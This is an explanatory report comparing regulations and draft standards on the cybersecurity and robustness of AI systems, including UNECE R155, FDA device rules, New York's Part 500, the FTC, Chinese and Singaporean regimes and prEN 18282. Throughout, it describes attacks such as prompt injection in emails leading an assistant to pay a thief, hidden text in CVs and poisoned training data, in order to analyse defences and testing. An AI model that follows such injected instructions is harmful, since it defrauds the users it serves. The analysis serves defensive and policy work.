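itemis' *UNECE R155* explains that a manufacturer must pass two separate assessments. One covers its cybersecurity management system, meaning the procedures it uses to find and deal with risks from development until the cars are on the road. The resulting certificate lasts up to three years. The other covers the particular vehicle type, for which the manufacturer has to present a risk assessment, the protections it chose and the tests it ran. A new type that fails either assessment can't go on sale in the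 EU. The manufacturer must also report at least once a year on the attacks it has monitored, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) provides for penalties if production doesn't match the approval.

Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that only the vehicle manufacturer can obtain the approval. The firm that writes the sign-recognition software therefore has no direct duty. The manufacturer has to identify the risks its suppliers introduce and pass security requirements on to them, usually by contract. The authority then has only one company to deal with, but that company may know little about how its supplier trained the model.

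The official text on EUR-Lex defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may result in harm, and a vulnerability as a weakness that threats can exploit. A sticker on a stop sign fits these definitions, but the regulation's annex of example threats concentrates on networks, updates and the vehicle's code. An assessor who worked only from the annex might therefore approve a car without asking about stickers. Ordinary faults, such as failing to recognise a construction zone, come under other approval rules, for instance UN Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping.

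### Medical devices

In the United States, companies that apply to market a "cyber device" must comply with section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect in March 2023. A cyber device is roughly a medical device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The applicant must have a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities after sale, list the device's software components and supply security updates. It must also maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device is secure. The FDA can reject an application that doesn't show this, and a company that later fails to maintain the processes breaks the law.

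The statute does not mention poisoned data or adversarial examples, but the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers both. According to National Law Review, the threats in the guidance include data poisoning, model evasion (inputs crafted to fool the model), model theft and data leakage.

The draft also lists performance drift and overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely to cope with new ones. Most engineers would regard both as faults, but the FDA includes them because an attacker could cause either on purpose. A company that sees its model getting worse therefore has to consider whether an attacker is responsible, rather than assume that the patients or scanners have changed.

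The draft was still out for comment and not for implementation when Blue Goat Cyber, a firm that helps device makers with security, reviewed its status on 22 October 2026. The FDA's general guidance on device cybersecurity is final. The current version replaced one from June 2025, and its recommendations are also non-binding, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026).

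Even so, the draft already seems to affect applications. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that represents device makers, reports in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's security questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning. Some concerned products that don't connect to the internet and have only a USB port. This is one firm's impression of its own clients' experience, but it isn't surprising. Applicants need the reviewer's approval, and answering is usually quicker than arguing that a draft isn't binding.

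For faults, the FDA relies on the evidence of safety and effectiveness in the application, on mandatory reports of deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, and on recalls. Most recalls are voluntary, though the agency can order one. A company can also ask for approval of future changes to its model when it first applies. Under the FDA's final guidance on these predetermined change control plans, the company can make the approved changes without a new submission if it follows the plan exactly (Ballard Spahr, 2025).

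Suppose the maker of an X-ray model expects hospitals to buy new machines. Its plan could say that the model will be retrained on images from each new machine, and set a minimum accuracy for releasing the update. When a hospital upgrades, the company can update the model within weeks. The plan is less useful against attacks, because the company can't describe a defence against a method nobody has thought of yet. The FDA doesn't normally require a new application for a change that only strengthens security, but adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so it would be hard to fit adversarial training into that exception.

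### Banks and insurers in New York

The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) regulates more than 3,000 financial firms, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Its binding cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, requires firms to assess their risks, control access, supervise their suppliers, certify their compliance every year and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

On 16 October 2024, DFS sent these firms a letter about AI. It covers both criminals' use of AI and risks from a firm's own AI systems, as the law firm Alston & Bird explains. The letter lists threats such as AI-assisted impersonation and exposure of customers' data, and advises firms to watch for unusual queries that may be attempts to extract confidential information from an AI product. It adds no requirements to Part 500, as Data Privacy and Security Insider pointed out.

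Part 500 covers many attacks on AI because it applies to attempts to "misuse" an information system as well as to break-ins. A hidden instruction in an email that makes a bank's assistant pay a thief would seem to qualify. The regulation's requirement for a second proof of identity besides a password would not stop this attack, because the assistant has already logged in when it reads the email. That rule is one of the most concrete in the regulation, and since November 2025 it has applied to anyone who logs in to a firm's systems, according to the compliance workbook by Data Science & Engineering Experts (2026). The vaguer duty to assess risks is more useful here, because a firm that lets an assistant make payments should ask who else can influence it.

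Part 500 covers cybersecurity, so it does little about faults such as a loan model misjudging applicants because the economy has changed. DFS has separate guidance on AI in insurance underwriting and pricing. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies excluded AI agents from their guidance during 2026, while state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach.

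DFS sent two more letters on 21 May 2026. One warns that frontier models, the most capable AI models, can find and exploit software flaws very quickly. It mainly addresses attacks carried out with AI, not attacks on a bank's own AI. The other lists defensive measures for any period of heightened cyber threat, whether or not AI is involved. Neither letter creates new rules, but Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance* says firms are supposed to judge whether their existing programmes are still adequate. Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats* describes the letters as a preview of what examiners will expect.

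In September DFS added that the launch of a powerful new model can be a reason to update a risk assessment, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure* (Pape, 2026) reports that DFS also wants firms to find out where several critical functions depend on one provider, which its earlier guidance on suppliers did not cover. This matters for AI because a bank might buy a chatbot, a fraud detector and a coding assistant from three companies that all license the same model, so one successful attack could work on all three.

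New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) has not yet decided what to require for agents. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) reports that in early December the department asked firms how they use agents, how they control the agents' actions and what security risks they see. The answers will inform future policy.

DFS can take years to enforce Part 500. In 2026 the money-transfer company Order Express agreed to pay $250,000 for violations discovered after a 2022 ransomware attack, according to Law360's *Money Services Co. Fined $250K For Cyber Lapses*.

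### The Federal Trade Commission

Most American companies have no sector regulator with a cybersecurity rule, but nearly all are subject to the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC has used its unfairness power against AI faults. In December 2023 it settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it and had used poor-quality images with it. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years.

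Other cases concern companies' claims about their products. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, lacked the evidence to advertise that nobody could trick its system with a photo or video. A few months later the agency acted against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, although the tool got only 53% right in an independent test.

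These cases leave a gap because a company that exaggerates its product's resistance to attack is easier to sue than one that sells an equally weak product but makes no security claims. To sue the second company, the FTC would have to prove unfairness, including substantial injury to consumers.

In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement aimed instead at AI companies that distort their systems' answers to serve undisclosed ideological aims. Under the proposal, ordinary mistakes would not by themselves break the law, but overstating how rarely a system makes them could, according to Spencer Fane (2026). Preventing cyberattacks would raise no issue either, so a filter against prompt injection would not count as distortion. The comment period ended on 31 July, and the statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

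### State laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased models from theft. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

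The law mainly requires a developer to publish its own procedures and follow them, and it sets no minimum level of robustness. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If an assistant paid a thief $9,000 from each of a thousand customers' accounts, the $9 million loss would be far below that threshold.

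New York has a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Its requirements for developers start in January 2027, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Amendments gave the state's Department of Financial Services power to make rules for large developers and supervise them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026). A new unit under the attorney general will lead enforcement, according to PYMNTS's *New York Creates AI Enforcement Unit as States Step Up Oversight* (2026).

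A developer may have to send similar confidential reports to several states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that the states exchange these reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

### Whether Washington can override the states

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also led to a proposed statement in which the FTC argues that federal law displaces a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that, as of 29 November, none of the main attempts to override state AI laws was a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has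 the power to cancel state laws, and the digital rights group EFF (2026) makes the same argument about the FTC.

The objection looks strong. Congress can override state law, and agencies sometimes can when Congress has authorized them to, but a policy statement normally only explains how an agency intends to use its existing powers. Political pressure can still have an effect without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 act in May 2026, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued. EPIC complained that the new version, which relies mainly on notices to consumers, dropped important testing requirements.

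In June, a draft bill in Congress proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the House sent it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. California's and New York's laws deal mainly with transparency and incident reports, so the bill could affect most of their content. It would leave in place general law, including ordinary negligence, and rules for companies that use AI.

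One of the sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, has since called for a "floor", which would let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one. Someone would have to decide which law is better, and that is not obvious if, for example, one requires faster reports and the other an outside audit. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to start again under a new Democratic majority in the House. For now, developers have to comply with the state laws.

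### Britain's voluntary code

The British government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Its 13 principles are mainly for companies that develop or run AI systems. The code lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. It says companies should model the threats to their system, protect training data and prompts, check components from suppliers, test before release and provide security updates. The code later became the basis for a European standard.

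It deals with faults only where they may affect security. For instance, a company should monitor its system for sudden or gradual changes in behaviour, because these could be signs of an attack. This monitoring would also reveal an X-ray model that has started to fail on a new machine.

The code is voluntary, and no authority checks whether companies follow it. Its legal effect is likely to be indirect. Britain's data protection law requires appropriate security for personal data, so a company that lost customers' records through a prompt injection would have to explain why it had ignored the government's advice. A buyer can also make the code binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract.

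### China's tests before release

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. A national standard that took effect in November 2025, GB/T 45654, sets out what the assessment should cover. It is formally a recommendation, but providers need it for the filing, so it works much like a requirement.

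The standard sets numerical thresholds, which Article 15 of the AI Act does not. Inspectors take at least 4,000 random items from the training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The provider also puts at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those on a list of harmless questions. Without the limit on needless refusals, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

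Most of these tests check the content of answers, including for political content that the Chinese authorities forbid. A service can give up to 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass, and attackers would look for the questions that produce them. The standard also requires providers to monitor inputs for malicious material such as injection attacks, but sets no numerical target for this.

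A publicly available agent that produces text appears to fall under the same rules. But the percentages measure its answers, not its actions, so it could pass every question and still follow an emailed instruction to transfer money. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks, but only in general terms, so it doesn't by itself fill this gap.

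### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The framework recommends that they limit what an agent can access before they switch it on, decide which actions need human approval, and make particular people responsible for the agent. It also recommends that they test how the agent carries out whole tasks, including how it uses tools, then introduce it gradually and keep monitoring it.

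These measures work against both faults and attacks. An agent that can't pay new recipients won't send money to a thief after following a hidden instruction, or to a stranger after misreading an invoice. The framework is closer to the NCSC's advice to limit the damage than to the Chinese approach of testing answers. Companies face no penalty for ignoring it, so it probably most influences careful ones that want to know where to start.

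### Checking before sale or acting after harm

| Regime | Who is covered | Binding? | When an authority acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle recalls | Makers of vehicles and equipment | Yes | After a defect appears |
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle manufacturers | Yes | Before sale, then yearly reports |
| FDA, section 524B | Makers of connected devices | Yes | Before sale and afterwards |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Makers of AI devices | No | Reviewers already ask about it |
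| New York, Part 500 | Financial firms | Yes | Examinations and after incidents |
| FTC Act | Most US companies | Yes | After a harmful or deceptive practice |
| California frontier law | Largest AI developers | Yes | After a breach |
| New York frontier law | Largest AI developers | From January 2027 | Mostly after a breach |
| British code | Developers and operators | No | Never |
| Chinese standard | Public generative AI services | In effect | Before release |
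| Singapore framework | Organisations using agents | No | Never |

The best argument for written requirements and advance checks is that the threat of later punishment often fails to deter the people who cause harm. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that companies take too little care if they can't pay for all the harm they may cause, or if victims are unlikely to sue. Suppose a filter costs a provider €200,000 a year and prevents €300,000 in customer losses. If only half of those losses would have led to successful claims, the filter saves the provider only €150,000 in compensation, so a provider that cares only about money won't install it. A regulator can require the filter whether or not anyone sues.

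Review before sale can keep a faulty medical device from reaching patients. Suppose a company trains a cancer detector on scans from a public collection, and somebody has tampered with a few hundred of them so that the model misses certain tumours. An FDA reviewer who asks about data poisoning may discover that nobody checked where the scans came from, and can delay approval until somebody does. If the law applied only after harm, the device would go on sale. Doctors would probably assume the missed tumours were difficult cases, and few patients would ever learn that they had a claim.

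The argument for a general duty is that nobody has to predict the attack. Shavell also argued that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about their risks than the authorities do, which is often true of AI. A duty of reasonable care becomes stricter as knowledge spreads, without a new law. Security Boulevard's *NYDFS to Financial Sector* (2026) makes this argument about New York's May letter on frontier models. If new models let criminals find flaws in hours, a bank that takes a month to install updates may no longer be acting reasonably, even though the text of Part 500 has not changed.

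Suppose an AI assistant has passed a fixed list of tests, like China's, and researchers then publish a way to make it leak emails through a calendar invitation. The provider does nothing for six months, and thieves use it to steal emails. If the tests were the only rule, the provider would have complied throughout. Under the FTC Act, the agency could still argue that leaving a published flaw open for six months was unfair to customers, who could not protect themselves. China also has general data security laws, so a Chinese provider would not necessarily escape liability.

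It is harder for a company to know in advance how to comply with a general duty than with a specific rule. A small firm can follow a rule that requires a second proof of identity, but it may not know how much protection against prompt injection a regulator will later consider reasonable. Large firms can pay lawyers and testers to make an informed guess.

Regulators also have more options than the two approaches suggest, because they can decide the wording of a rule separately from the time of the check. Section 524B uses the general phrase "reasonable assurance", yet the FDA applies it before sale. New York's rule on proof of identity is precise, but DFS often learns only after an attack that a company has broken it. An early check matters more than precise wording for a cancer detector, because its errors may stay hidden for years. Attackers of an email assistant change their methods every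 few months, so a check before release soon goes out of date and the provider needs a duty to keep up with new attacks afterwards.

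## How standards turn the duty into tests

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a CV-ranking program to have an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, which an engineer can't measure directly. Somebody first has to decide which attacks matter for this product, how often each may succeed, and how to test for that. The most detailed attempt to organise these decisions is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European cybersecurity standard numbered prEN 18282. CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations of national standards bodies, circulated the draft for comment in May 2026. They sell the full text. The free sample includes the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions, but only the headings of the later clauses.

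The European Commission decides whether a finished standard is good enough to support the Act. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible and give objectively verifiable results. An instruction to "test the program with realistic hidden text" would not meet these criteria, because two laboratories could choose different tricks and reach opposite conclusions. If the standard required both laboratories to add the same list of skills in white type to the same 400 CVs and count how many reached the top twenty, they should get the same result.

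### The order of work

Clauses 6 to 12 of the draft follow the order in which a provider would do the work. The provider describes the circumstances in which the system operates, identifies the system's vulnerabilities and the threats that could exploit them, and works out the resulting risks. It then chooses measures, tests the system and documents the results.

The headings on measures form a grid. The rows are the attacks listed in Article 15: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The columns are the article's five verbs: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The draft defines "control", the least obvious of these, as limiting, containing or managing the consequences of an attack over time. Taking away an email assistant's access to payroll files is an example.

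The draft covers generative AI, including large language models, in a separate section of about a page, with no headings for the five verbs. That seems like little coverage for the systems most exposed to prompt injection, although other clauses may also apply to them, since the draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection.

The draft covers only AI-specific cybersecurity. Other standards cover passwords, servers, encryption and the overall risk management process, so a provider can't meet all of Article 15 by following this standard alone.

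### What counts as an attack

The draft's definitions settle some questions that the Act leaves open. The draft defines "model evasion" as an attack that changes the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. This covers white text of any length, including the forty extra skills. Those skills fit poorly under the definition of an adversarial example, which is an input with a "small perturbation".

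The draft standard's definition of direct prompt injection covers any attacker who gives a system instructions to influence it "contrary to its intended use". It doesn't require the attacker to be an outsider, so the committee seems to regard a jailbreaker with a valid account as an attacker. This supports the broader reading of "unauthorised third parties" in Article 15, but only weakly, because the draft's definition of cybersecurity refers to "malicious third parties" and a standard can't change what the Act means.

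A model flaw is defined as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that somebody exploits. According to a note, such flaws exist independently of attacks, so the definition should probably say "could exploit". Configuration includes the standing instructions a company writes for a language model, so badly written instructions can be a model flaw even if the model is excellent.

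The draft uses the Act's general definition of risk, which concerns the probability and severity of harm, but adds a separate definition of cybersecurity risk based on "loss or disruption". A note to the second definition mentions harm to an organisation. When an applicant cheats the ranking program, the employer may lose very little, because the cheat might do the job well. The main victim is the honest applicant in twenty-first place, whom a provider would overlook if it counted only losses to organisations.

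### The ranking program, step by step

Suppose the provider of the CV-ranking program wants to follow the draft. The figures below are made up, except for the share of CVs with hidden text. The later clauses may require more than the steps below, or different ones.

**Circumstances.** The program accepts PDFs from anyone through a public website. In graduate hiring season, 5,000 applications arrive in a week, and recruiters read little beyond the top twenty. The provider also lists what it must protect, including the old CVs used for training, the language model it downloaded, the scoring model's parameters and the text extractor's settings. This step produces two pieces of evidence, a written description of the system and an inventory with a version number for each item.

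**Vulnerabilities.** The engineers find that the extractor passes on text invisible to readers, and that long lists of skills raise the score wherever they appear. They also find that customers' hiring records go into the next training set unchecked. They record each weakness in a register, with a sample file that reproduces it.

Applicants may use a trick they saw in a video, a website may hand out CV templates with hidden text, and a competitor may send thousands of CVs to copy the model. A table links each threat to the weakness it would exploit and, later, to the measures against it.

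**Risks.** Customers run 200,000 CVs a year through the program. If about 1% contain hidden text, as Zhang and colleagues found at hireEZ, that makes 2,000 manipulated CVs. If 15% of these reach a top twenty they would otherwise have missed, 300 other applicants a year lose their place. The provider decides to accept at most 30 lost places a year, or 1.5% of the manipulated CVs. Copying the model would cost the provider money but harm no applicant directly, so this risk gets a lower priority under the Act. The evidence is the calculation, its assumptions and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk.

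**Measures.** The provider could fill in two rows of the grid like this:

| | Hidden text in a CV | Poisoned training files |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Score only text that is visible on the page | Accept records only from identified customers |
| Detect | Compare the extracted text with an image of the page | Look for odd phrases that occur mainly in top-scoring files |
| Respond | Send the CV to a recruiter | Stop the release of the new model |
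| Resolve | Correct the extractor and rank the vacancy again | Remove the files and retrain |
| Control | Limit how many points a list of skills can add | Keep one customer's records out of other customers' models |

The evidence includes the design documents, the code changes and records showing that each measure is switched on.

The engineers take 400 CVs that rank just outside the top twenty, add hidden text to each and run them again. Before the measures, 60 of them reach the top twenty, compared with 6 afterwards. That is a rate of 1.5%, which is the provider's limit. But with only 400 CVs, the provider can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%, which would mean up to 60 lost places a year. To be 95% confident of staying within the limit, it could allow no more than one successful attack among the 400. Whether the provider can accept six successful attacks or only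 one therefore depends on how it wrote its acceptance criterion.

The draft also has a heading for assumptions about what the attacker knows. The 400 CVs represent applicants who copy a known trick. An applicant who can try fifty versions on a demonstration account would probably do better, so the test report has to state which kind of attacker the result covers.

Testing for poisoned data is more expensive. The engineers could add 50 files containing an odd phrase to a copy of the training data, check whether their filters catch the files, and then train a model to see whether the phrase raises scores. Another heading covers the events that call for testing, which would include retraining.

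**Documents.** The documentation clause has a heading for each earlier step and one for the instructions for use, which might warn the employer not to switch off the comparison with the page image to save time. An inspector who doubts the 1.5% limit can trace it back to the 30 lost places and ask why the provider thought that number acceptable.

### How much the provider decides

The introduction to prEN 18282 says that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk and that its measures don't guarantee protection against all attacks. It also says that some techniques are less mature or less available for some kinds of system. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation.

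The exception makes sense for the ranking program, whose provider can check the supplier of a downloaded language model but not the data used to train it. But a provider could also use the exception to avoid an effective measure because it is expensive. Two companies with the same product might justify different alternatives, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's wish to leave no room for arbitrary choices.

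According to the scope, the standard provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure works well enough, and one section is called "Acceptance criteria". That section shares a page with two others on testing and the start of the clause on documentation, which leaves little room for separate limits for each kind of product. A single limit would not suit all products, since an attack that succeeds 1.5% of the time may be tolerable in recruitment but not in cancer screening. But a provider that sets its own limit has an interest in choosing a lenient one. Article 9 of the Act helps a little by requiring thresholds to be set before the test, so the provider can't adjust them to fit the result.

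### Other standards and catalogues

ETSI EN 304 223 is the standard closest to a checklist. ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, developed it from the British code of practice and kept the code's 13 principles. The standard divides these into detailed requirements for every stage from design to the end of a system's life, and assigns most of the requirements to the developer or the operator.

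Some of these requirements are easy to check. Developers who pass a model on to others have to supply a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anybody alters the file. An auditor can compare two hashes in seconds, but a match doesn't rule out a backdoor that the model's own maker planted. Developers also have to test a system's security before release. An auditor can confirm that they did, but the standard doesn't set a maximum success rate for attacks. Following the ETSI standard also doesn't bring the legal presumption of conformity, because the Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC.

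ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on measuring the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second part, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove a property mathematically for a whole range of inputs. For the ranking program, the engineers might try to prove that adding one month of experience never changes an applicant's score by more than a tenth of a point. If the proof fails, they have more work to do. But they choose the property and the range themselves, and it is hard to define a range that covers every paragraph an applicant might hide.

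ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems and ways to deal with them. The European cybersecurity draft adapts definitions of data poisoning and model theft from ISO/IEC 27090, which it still cited as a draft in May 2026. A provider could use ISO/IEC 27090 as a source of threats and measures for the grid, but can't pass or fail it because it is guidance.

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new edition of its attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2). The taxonomy separates attacks on predictive AI, such as image classifiers, from attacks on generative AI. It classifies them by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they happen, and it describes defences and their limits. Shared names help two companies tell whether they tested for the same thing,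 but NIST doesn't prescribe a test. The ranking program could belong in both halves of the taxonomy because it uses a language model to produce a prediction.

| Document | What it specifies | Pass mark for resisting attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security practices for developers and operators | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Ways to measure or prove robustness | None |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Threats and possible countermeasures | None |
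| NIST AI 100-2 | Names and categories for attacks and defences | None |
| prEN 18282 | Risk analysis, measures, tests and documents | Has a section on acceptance criteria |

China's standard for generative AI has pass marks, but only for the content of answers. A pass mark for resisting attacks would also have to specify the attacker's skill, knowledge and number of attempts, and a committee would have to revise these as attackers improved.

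### Behind schedule

The Commission first asked for the AI standards in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. When it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers but do not write the standards.

According to the catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft cybersecurity standard went out for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its deadline of 27 August 2025. The catalogue gave 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. As of early December 2026, no result of the consultation is known. If the standard appears in January, providers will have less than eleven months before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply, and the Commission still has to assess the standard and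 cite it in the Official Journal during that time.

One of the main standards, EN 18286 on quality management, has been published, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July overview from Luxembourg's official quality portal. A quality management system is the set of procedures by which a company designs, tests and corrects its products. The Commission had considered whether an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, would be enough, but concluded that it used a fundamentally different concept of risk. The new standard can help ensure that the ranking company runs its tests and keeps the results, but it sets requirements for the company's procedures, not for the program's resistance to hidden text.

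Progress on accuracy and robustness is harder to follow because the committee has renumbered the series. The German standards body's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft dated January 2027. But the summary there describes a standard on transparency, and the Luxembourg overview also calls part 2 "Transparency", so the German title is probably a leftover. A separate entry for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows that work on a new part 4, called simply "Accuracy", began on 4 August 2026.

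| Standard | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Available since 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Out for comment in May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Probably transparency | Draft dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Work began in August 2026 |

Neither the July overview nor the new part's title shows where robustness now belongs. The standard on attacks therefore appears to be well ahead of the one on faults, although the Act's wording is stricter on faults. The provider of the ranking program can already buy a draft that deals with white text, but may have to wait much longer for one that deals with two-column CVs. Following the cybersecurity standard won't give the provider a presumption of conformity on robustness, because the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* limits that presumption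 to the requirements that a standard covers.

The Act allows the Commission to write its own substitute, called common specifications. In its February reply, the Commission said it had no plans to do so for now but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help engineers but wouldn't carry the same legal presumption.

### Speed against consensus

In October 2025 the boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC's technical work adopted an "exceptional package of measures", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) mentions a decision on 30 September about proposals for new standards. That decision was also meant to help the AI committee.

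The package cuts the number of stages before publication, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). It also lets a smaller group finish the most delayed drafts, which concern trustworthiness, datasets and bias. Supporters point out that the measures are temporary and keep the public consultation as the final step. Several committee members replied that a smaller group and fewer stages weaken the principle of consensus, and that the shortcut could seriously harm standardisation.

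The supporters' best argument is that having no standard hurts firms, especially small ones. A small group can also write a more coherent text than dozens of people who each defend one paragraph.

Consensus matters more here than for most technical standards. As CMS notes, companies often use standards to make products work together, as with video formats. If a video standard turns out badly, companies can choose another. But a weak AI standard would let providers claim the presumption of conformity for products that don't protect people well. The fast-tracked drafts also involve choices that can't be settled on technical grounds, such as how many errors an employer may accept for one group of applicants in return for fewer errors overall. People left out of the small group can still object during the consultation, but by then the structure of the text is harder to change.

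The sixteen-month postponement of the Act's high-risk rules has weakened the case for shortcuts but not removed it, because providers need the standards well before the rules apply to redesign and test their products. The package also seems to have missed its target. CMS reported that the standards were due by the end of 2026, but work on the accuracy part only began that August.

### Who can follow the drafting

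The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that large technology companies dominate the committee, and asked for the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the meeting minutes to be made public.

The Commission replied that a committee questionnaire had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. It also said that the committee's online platform records only which national body appointed each expert, so outsiders can't check the figure. A headcount also doesn't measure influence, because a company can pay an employee to attend every meeting, while a charity may manage only a few. The EU gives the trade union confederation about €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, and AI is a small part of that work. The Commission acknowledges that such groups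 still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

The legal dispute is about public access to documents produced before a standard takes effect. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to finished harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling doesn't apply to drafts and minutes, because they have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to those documents.

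Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration, because the Commission monitors the drafting of standards and reviews their content before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to be more open, and made several suggestions. Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made that request public.

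Committees make most of their choices in drafts, even though the Commission is right that a draft binds nobody. A job applicant who wonders why a provider may replace one security measure with another can't look up who proposed that rule, who objected or why. Publishing minutes and affiliations would make this information public without giving away the text that the standards bodies sell. Some experts might become more cautious in meetings, but that seems a small drawback when the rules carry this much legal weight.

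### One standard for every product

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on assessing robustness under the AI Act, argues that general standards can't give providers enough direction. According to the paper, robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system has to withstand, and where people use it. The use case, the data and the model all influence the choice of test.

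A hospital wants its X-ray model's diagnoses to stay correct when it buys a new scanner, so the provider should test the model with different machines, doses and patient positions. An employer wants its ranking program to put the same applicants near the top whether their CVs have one column or two. A general instruction to "test under foreseeable variation" would apply to both, but each provider would have to work out nearly everything itself and could choose variations that its product already handles.

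But a general standard has practical advantages. The European committee already had 35 standards in development in July 2026 and was late with the main ones. If it had to write another for every high-risk use, from exam marking to border control, most providers would probably wait years. A company that sells one model to both hospitals and insurers would also have to reconcile several standards. New products often fit no existing category. And a committee with experts from a single industry might write tests that suit that industry's products.

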